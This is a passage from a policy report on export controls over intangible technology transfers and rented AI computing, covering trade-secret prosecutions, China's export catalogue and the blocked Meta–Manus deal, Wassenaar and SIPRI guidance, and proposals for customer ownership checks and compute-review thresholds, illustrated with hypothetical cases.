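Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and then founded his own company in Shanghai to build AI computing systems. He did not tell Google about either. In an application to a Shanghai talent program, he wrote that he would help China develop computing infrastructure on par with the international level. While he was in China in late 2023, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office so that he appeared to be at work.

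In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of trade-secret theft. For theft, prosecutors had to show that the information was secret and valuable, that Google had taken reasonable steps to protect it, and that Ding took it knowingly for someone else's benefit. Economic espionage also requires intent to benefit a foreign government or its agents, or knowledge that the theft will do so. The defence argued that Google had not protected the documents well enough to make them trade secrets, since thousands of employees could open them.

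The jury did not have to find that any file was on the Commerce Control List or had reached China. Trade-secret law is broader than export control in that respect, but it applies only if the owner wants to keep the information secret. If Google had sold the same designs to Ding's company, there would have been no theft, and only export law could have stopped the sale. Trade-secret law also doesn't prevent engineers from using their general skills at a new employer. As in John Reece Roth's case, prosecutors had unusually good documentary evidence.

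### China restricts its own know-how

China controls technology exports through a catalogue that lists technologies as "prohibited" or "restricted". Companies may not export prohibited technologies. To export restricted ones, they must get provisional approval before negotiating and a licence after signing the contract. The controls cover patent transfers, licensing and technical services, so they can apply even when no product leaves the country.

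In August 2020, China added several AI technologies to the restricted list, including software that recommends content to individual users. The United States was then pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, whose most valuable asset was its recommendation system. ByteDance said it would comply with the Chinese rule, so a sale that included the algorithm would need approval from both Beijing and Washington. China has since used the catalogue to protect other industries it leads, adding methods for making rare-earth magnets in 2023 and battery materials in 2025.

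Beijing also limits travel by people with valuable knowledge. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. According to *The Information*, some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. The American rules require licences for certain work and disclosures but do not generally stop specialists from travelling abroad.

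#### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research and data analysis with little supervision. Chinese engineers developed it at a start-up called Butterfly Effect, which moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

In January 2026, China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese laws on technology exports, export control and foreign investment. The *Financial Times* reported in March that the authorities had barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China. On 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, prohibited the deal and told the parties to undo it. Meta maintained that the deal was lawful.

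China blocked the purchase through its security review of foreign investment, not through a public finding that Manus had exported a listed technology. It therefore did not have to show which part of the product was in the catalogue. It also treated Manus as subject to Chinese review even though the company had moved abroad. By contrast, a start-up in the same position would seem to fall outside the headquarters test in the American rule of November 2026.

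The order could reverse the transfer of shares and money, but it could not undo what Meta's engineers had already learned from Manus's code and staff. The travel ban addressed that problem more directly because it kept inside China two of the people who knew the product best while officials reviewed the sale.

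## Guidance for exporters and cloud providers, from 2006 to the present proposals

Transfers of files, logins and skills don't pass through customs, so most of the work of controlling them falls to companies. Governments publish guidance to help, including advisory opinions, answers to common questions, lists of warning signs and model compliance programs. This guidance has no legal force of its own, but it can make existing law easier to follow.

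Guidance is most useful when companies disagree about what a rule means. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters still needed licences to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It was responding to confusion in the industry, as Crowell & Moring explain, but it took a year to clear that confusion up. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* concludes that exporters cannot judge a sale by the buyer's location alone and have to find out who owns and controls the buyer.

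Published warning signs also matter because many licence requirements depend on what an exporter knows. After BIS told foundries in 2023 which features suggested an AI chip, a foundry that ignored them could hardly claim not to have known. If several governments publish the same guidance, a company with offices in those countries may need only one set of procedures.

An agency cannot use guidance to give itself new powers or create penalties. If the law does not treat a login as an export, the agency cannot fine a provider for allowing one. It can make a recommendation binding by writing it into a licence, but only for shipments that need one. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the Trump administration has imposed many of the Diffusion Rule's customer checks case by case or through agreements with individual countries.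 When it authorized chip exports to certain Middle Eastern countries, it said the licences would carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

### The Wassenaar best practices of 2006

The Wassenaar Arrangement's two-page *Best Practices for Implementing Intangible Transfer of Technology Controls* (2006) recommends the following measures to member states.

| Subject | What the members agreed to support | Gap for hosted software and rented computing |
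|---|---|---|
| Definitions | National laws that say what counts as an intangible export, when it happens and which transfers need control, with exemptions for public information and basic research | No common answer on whether using a program on someone else's server is an export |
| Outreach | Handbooks, seminars and direct contact with companies, universities and individuals that have controlled technology | A company that rents out chips may have no controlled technology |
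| Self-regulation | Help with compliance programs, and encouragement to appoint export control officers | No advice on checking cloud customers |
| Records | For licensed transfers, a record of the technology, the dates and the end user, open to inspection | A rental that needs no licence produces no such record |
| Audits and investigations | Regular compliance checks, training for investigators and lawful monitoring of suspects | The checks cover those who transfer controlled technology |
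| Penalties | Sanctions for violators that are proportionate and strong enough to deter | No penalty where national law sees no export |
| Information sharing | Voluntary exchange about suspicious attempts to acquire controlled technology | A customer who rents a machine does not acquire it |

The document covers skills as well as files, because its definition of technology includes instruction, training and consulting. It does not mention hosted software or rented computing, which is understandable because commercial cloud computing was only beginning in 2006. Almost all of its measures assume that one person passes technology to another.

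The record-keeping measure is weak even for ordinary files because it applies to licensed transfers, which the government already knows about. Investigators have more to learn from transfers for which nobody sought a licence.

### Why 42 members find it hard to go further

The members have continued to agree on controls for particular products. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) lists several for surveillance technology, including controls on equipment that intercepts mobile phones (2012), systems for operating spyware (2013) and tools that extract data from locked devices (2019). The control on gate-all-around design software followed in 2021, and the current list dates from December 2025.

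These decisions establish which products need control, but not what counts as exporting them over a network. Bromley and Brockmann found that states still disagree about who the exporter is when software runs in the cloud, which step of the transaction requires a licence, and whether using a program without downloading it is an export. The 2006 document asked each member to define an intangible export in its own law, but did not ask them all to use the same definition.

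A common definition would need every member's consent, including Russia's. Many of the other members restrict technology sales to Russia because of its war against Ukraine, which is also a member. A detailed guide to spotting disguised customers would therefore also go to Russia, whose suppliers those members are trying to stop. For the same reason, they are reluctant to share information about suspicious purchases with the whole group.

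The Wassenaar Arrangement's membership also fits the cloud market poorly. Neither China nor any of the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) is a member. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand base their controls on the EU's dual-use list, which incorporates the Wassenaar list, but this gives their officials no guidance on how to treat a login to a cloud service.

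Smaller groups can move faster. An EU technical expert group helps develop guidelines on intangible transfers. France and Britain started the Pall Mall Process in 2024, and 27 states, not including Russia, have endorsed its voluntary code on commercial hacking tools, which commits them to using export controls and reviewing their guidance to exporters. A similar group for rented computing could include countries with large data centers, whether or not they belong to Wassenaar.

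### What SIPRI found in 2018 and 2024

For their 2018 study, Bromley and Maletta gathered information from licensing authorities and from compliance officers at companies, universities and research institutes. Companies that operated in several countries particularly wanted standard rules for the cloud. They needed to know whether the server's location mattered and what security measures were sufficient. Bromley and Maletta concluded that no international best-practice document was this detailed, and that the EU had the best chance of producing one.

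They also recommended that governments:

- agree on the meaning of terms such as "public domain" and "basic scientific research"
- combine export controls with visa checks, reviews of foreign acquisitions and self-regulation by researchers
- keep the officials who issue visas in contact with those who issue export licences
- write guidance for particular sectors, with security requirements in proportion to the risk
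- organize outreach by type of technology, because research institutes often have more in common with companies than with universities

Bromley and Maletta were more optimistic about enforcement than the phrase "intangible transfer" might suggest. Finding a reason to investigate is harder than gathering evidence, because once investigators have a suspicion, they can use business documents, internal messages and payments. Specialists who travel to share know-how also often bring notes or files, as John Reece Roth did.

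Héau and Brockmann (2024), in *Intangible Transfers of Technology and Software*, studied transfers of missile technology. They collected 22 cases and used them to develop a typology of violations, which names nine routes:

| Route | Example | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared servers | Uploading controlled training materials | Poor access control or no encryption |
| Customers and suppliers abroad | Sending blueprints or manuals | No compliance system along the supply chain |
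| Sales, including through intermediaries | Selling aircraft-modeling software | Poor checks on the buyer and end use |
| Foreign investment | Giving a new owner access to secret designs | No screening of the investment |
| Files opened to foreign visitors | Giving a visiting researcher access to controlled data | Poor screening and access control |
| Expertise shared with foreign visitors | Working together on hypersonic flight | Misunderstanding of the research exemptions |
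| Visits abroad | Analyzing a failed rocket launch | Lack of awareness |
| Remote teaching | Training by video call | Poor information security |
| Paid advice | Selling engineering expertise | Poor checks on the buyer |

The typology shows how violations can happen but does not measure how often each kind occurs. Most public cases come from the United States, which has broader controls than many countries and publicizes its prosecutions. Rented computing power fits none of the nine routes, and a hosted program fits the first route only where national law treats using the program as a transfer.

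One of the two cases that bear directly on cloud guidance involved 3D Systems, an American 3D-printing company. It emailed controlled design files to its Chinese subsidiary to get price quotes, and its email system backed them up to a server in Germany. US authorities alleged 151 violations between 2012 and 2019, and the company accepted penalties of up to $27 million. It had not labelled its controlled files properly, so routine quotes and backups became illegal exports, though nobody appears to have intended to help a missile program. The first signs of trouble came from a customer's voluntary disclosure and a federal agent's outreach visit, which suggests that outreach can uncover violations as well as prevent them.

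In the other case, Jonathan Soong sold flight-modeling software to Beihang University in Beijing through an intermediary and arranged for the university to receive the passcodes. Better instructions would not have helped, because he knew that the university was on the Entity List. He received a 20-month prison sentence. Soong's job at a research association included both selling software licences and screening customers. An employer can reduce this risk by giving the two tasks to different people.

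Héau and Brockmann recommend that members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of 35 countries, publish guidance with case studies. The group has an enforcement handbook, but only its members' licensing and enforcement officers can read it. Héau and Brockmann also want governments to tell one another about deals they discouraged informally, because a suspicious buyer may try another country even without a formal refusal.

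### What modern guidance could contain

#### A common definition of access

The 2026 restriction on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, shows how an undefined term can cause trouble. IAPS notes that the commerce secretary's letter covered taking a model out of the United States "in any manner" but did not make clear whether that included using one online. IAPS assumes that Anthropic read the letter broadly, because the company shut off access to the models.

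Guidance could avoid this by distinguishing four events:

1. A customer receives a copy of a program or the key that unlocks it.
2. A customer reads or downloads controlled technology.
3. A customer operates a program that stays on the provider's server.
4. A customer runs its own programs on the provider's chips, directly or through a managed platform.

American rules treat the first two as exports when they cross a border, but BIS has not historically treated the other two that way. Bromley and Brockmann recommend that governments review their policies on cloud servers and hosted software and compare cases. Even if governments reached different answers, providers could see where they differed if each government published which of the four events required a licence.

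#### Customers and their owners

The most detailed American design for customer checks is still a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed but never completed. The law-firm summary *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024) explains that each American provider would have needed a written program based on its own risks. Many companies would have had to collect more information than they already did to confirm a customer's beneficial owners.

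Ownership is hard to assess partly because American rules and proposals use different tests. For example, a Chinese company on the Entity List might own 40 percent of a Singaporean cloud customer, while many small investors own the rest.

- Under the 2024 proposal, the provider would have had to identify the Chinese company, because its share exceeds 25 percent.
- Under the Affiliates Rule of 2025, the Entity List restrictions extend to companies that listed entities own by 50 percent or more. The customer falls below that level, but MassPoint's *New BIS "Affiliates Rule"* (2025) explains that an exporter still has duties if the facts suggest that a listed company controls its customer.
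- Under the November 2026 rule, the answer depends on whether the Chinese company counts as the customer's ultimate parent.

The government suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year as part of its truce with China. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) advised companies to check their business partners' ownership against three government lists before the rule's expected return in November. One standard form could collect the facts for all these tests, including each owner's share, voting rights, board seats and headquarters.

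#### A threshold for closer review

Checking every customer this thoroughly would be wasteful. Tan suggests starting with companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and auditing other customers when they pass a certain amount of computing, but does not specify the amount. The threshold has to be well below the legal limit of 12 million TPP, or a customer could avoid review by dividing its work between two providers. A quarter of the limit, for example, would be 3 million TPP, or about 190 H100s or 83 B200s, which is far more than a university with one modern server would have.

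Above that level, the provider could confirm the customer's ultimate owner, ask what the work is for and require the customer to sign a statement listing any other computing it rents.

#### Records for an audit

The 2006 best practices call for keeping records for "an appropriate period of time". Modern guidance could specify the number of years and also require records of large rentals that need no licence. A useful record would show the customer and its owner, any reseller, the number and type of chips, the dates and the chip-hours. Providers already collect most of this for billing, and they can record all of it without reading a customer's files.

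Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* reports that the 2024 proposal would have required providers to send BIS annual certifications covering their own programs and their resellers'. Occasional audits of the underlying records would still be necessary, because a provider can easily sign a certificate without much thought.

#### Conditions for hosted design tools

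Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* sets out when BIS has historically seen no export in hosted software. The foreign user must not be able to download the program and must not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. A vendor of chip-design software could turn this into working conditions:

- Disable downloads, including temporary copies in the memory of the customer's computer.
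- Separate controlled design kits and licensed blocks from the rest of the service, and open them only to people who may receive them.
- Identify each user as well as the company that pays.
- Investigate accounts that several companies seem to share, or that people use from unexpected countries.

Bromley and Maletta pass on legal advice that a company storing controlled data with a cloud provider should have a contract that limits where the data may be sent and stored, and explains how the provider will keep out unauthorized people, including its own administrators. The contract should also give the customer a right to audit and require prompt notice of suspected breaches. They found that providers were often unable or unwilling to give such assurances. A small design company cannot force a large provider to change its terms, but several governments might be able to by supporting standard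 clauses.

#### A contact point for doubtful cases

A provider that is still unsure after these checks can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, but the first cloud opinion took about three months, which is too long for a customer who wants chips next week. An office that handled cloud cases could give quick provisional answers and publish the recurring ones with names removed.

Companies may not ask an agency for guidance unless they have a reason to. The EU's 2021 regulation lets authorities require licences for unlisted surveillance tools, and companies are supposed to notify them of certain risky sales. Bromley and Brockmann report no known case in which a government or a company had used this provision. They suggest its narrow wording may be why, but a company also has little to gain from asking a question that might lose it the sale. An agency could encourage companies to ask by treating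 an honest and complete question as evidence of good faith if the deal later turned out to be illegal.

### Cost, privacy and small providers

Customer checks would raise providers' costs. Crowell & Moring expects providers to need documentation for individual transactions if Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act. But foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers already have to perform due diligence under the November 2026 rule, and a list of sufficient steps could reduce what they spend on legal advice about how to comply. The burden on the government is a stronger objection. BIS already struggles to enforce its hardware controls, and reports on thousands of small customers would be useless if nobody had time to read them, which is another reason for a review threshold.

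The strength of privacy objections depends on what providers collect. Chip hours and ownership reveal much less than a customer's code or training data. Providers would have to look more closely at a customer's work to apply the exemption for recommender systems, but only if the customer claims it. Héau and Brockmann caution that governments should use visa checks and similar screening carefully to avoid discriminating against researchers. For cloud customers, this means checking where a company has its headquarters and who controls it, rather than suspecting engineers because they are Chinese.

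Small providers have the strongest complaint about cost. Héau and Brockmann found that many young space companies have no export control department, and a cloud company with 20 employees may not have one either. Exempting all small providers would be a mistake, though, because a customer that wanted to hide a large project could divide it among them. Basing the duties on how much computing each customer rents would be safer. With a review threshold of 3 million TPP, a provider with 100 H100s would never have to make a detailed check, and a small company that rented all of its 500 H100s to one customer would have to make only one.

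### A design start-up with a Malaysian subsidiary

Suppose a chip-design start-up in Shanghai has a subsidiary in Penang, Malaysia. Engineers in Penang log in to an American vendor's design software on a server in California, and colleagues in Shanghai use some of the same logins. They are designing an AI chip and want a Taiwanese foundry to make it.

| Question | Present position | What could settle or change it |
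|---|---|---|
| Is using the program from Penang an export? | No, on BIS's 2014 reasoning, if no code, key or controlled technology leaves the server | Guidance confirming that the opinion still applies |
| Is using it from Shanghai an export? | No, on the same reasoning, even if it is a gate-all-around design tool | New law, if the government wants a different answer |
| Can a Chinese engineer in Penang open the foundry's design kit? | If the kit contains controlled American technology, this can count as a reexport to China | Guidance on classifying kits and limiting access |
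| What if the parent is on the Entity List? | The vendor needs a licence to send it software or keys, but hosted use may still involve no export | New law |
| Can Penang send the finished design to Shanghai? | This depends on American and Malaysian law, and on how each classifies the file | Guidance from each government, and cooperation if they disagree |
| Can the foundry make the chip? | It has to presume that this is a controlled AI chip, and the Chinese parent leaves fewer ways to rebut that | The existing foundry rule |

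The vendor could discover most of the relevant facts. An ownership form would name the Shanghai parent, and login records would show people in China using accounts that belong to Penang. At present, the vendor could refuse the customer under its own policy, but a competitor could legally accept it. Of the two versions of the Remote Access Security Act, only the House's would let BIS require a licence for such use.

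The foundry check makes this gap less serious for a chip made in Taiwan, but not for one made in China.

### Three hundred chips at each of three providers

Suppose an AI company in Singapore has a parent in Hangzhou, China. It rents 300 H100s from each of three unrelated providers, in Johor (Malaysia), Osaka and Frankfurt, and trains one model across all three sites with its own software.

300 × 15,824 ≈ 4.7 million TPP at each provider

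900 × 15,824 ≈ 14.2 million TPP in total

Each provider is at about 40 percent of the 12 million limit, but the customer's total is nearly a fifth above it. The providers would not necessarily notice even if the customer used newer chips. The Federal Register rule of January 2026 places the H200 below 21,000 TPP, so 300 of them at each provider would stay under 6.3 million. With 300 B200s, each provider would be at 10.8 million, just below the limit, and the customer's total would be 32.4 million.

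If dividing the work added no overhead, 900 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about 129 days. That is a useful amount of computing, though far less than frontier training uses.

Without a review threshold, each provider might see only a medium-sized Singaporean customer. A threshold of 3 million TPP would lead all three to ask about ownership and learn of the Hangzhou parent. They would also ask about other rentals, and if the customer answered truthfully, each would know that the combined total was above 12 million.

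They still would not know whether anyone needed a licence. The definition of linked data centers that Morrison Foerster describes does not make clear whether a customer's own software can link the data centers of unrelated providers. BIS could settle that in guidance, but to count all the chips a customer rents, even for unrelated jobs at unconnected sites, it would have to change the rule.

The customer might instead lie about its other rentals. A signed false statement would help an honest provider show it did not know the truth, and would give investigators evidence. But nobody would discover the lie without comparing the three providers' records. BIS could require reports from the Johor provider as a condition of licences for new chips, but the Japanese and German governments would have to collect the information from the Osaka and Frankfurt providers under their own laws and agree to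 share it.

Wassenaar's information-sharing recommendation is a poor basis for that agreement because it concerns attempts to acquire controlled technology and would include Russia but not Malaysia. The governments involved could instead agree to exchange only a customer's name, its ultimate owner and its total TPP. They would also need a common way to recognize the same owner under different company names.

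If the customer replaced the Frankfurt provider with one in Virginia, sharing information would not be enough. American officials might know about all 900 chips, but BIS's November rule does not cover the 300 in Virginia, and the 600 abroad would come to about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the limit. BIS could not require a licence for the Virginia chips until Congress gave it clear authority over remote access inside the United States.
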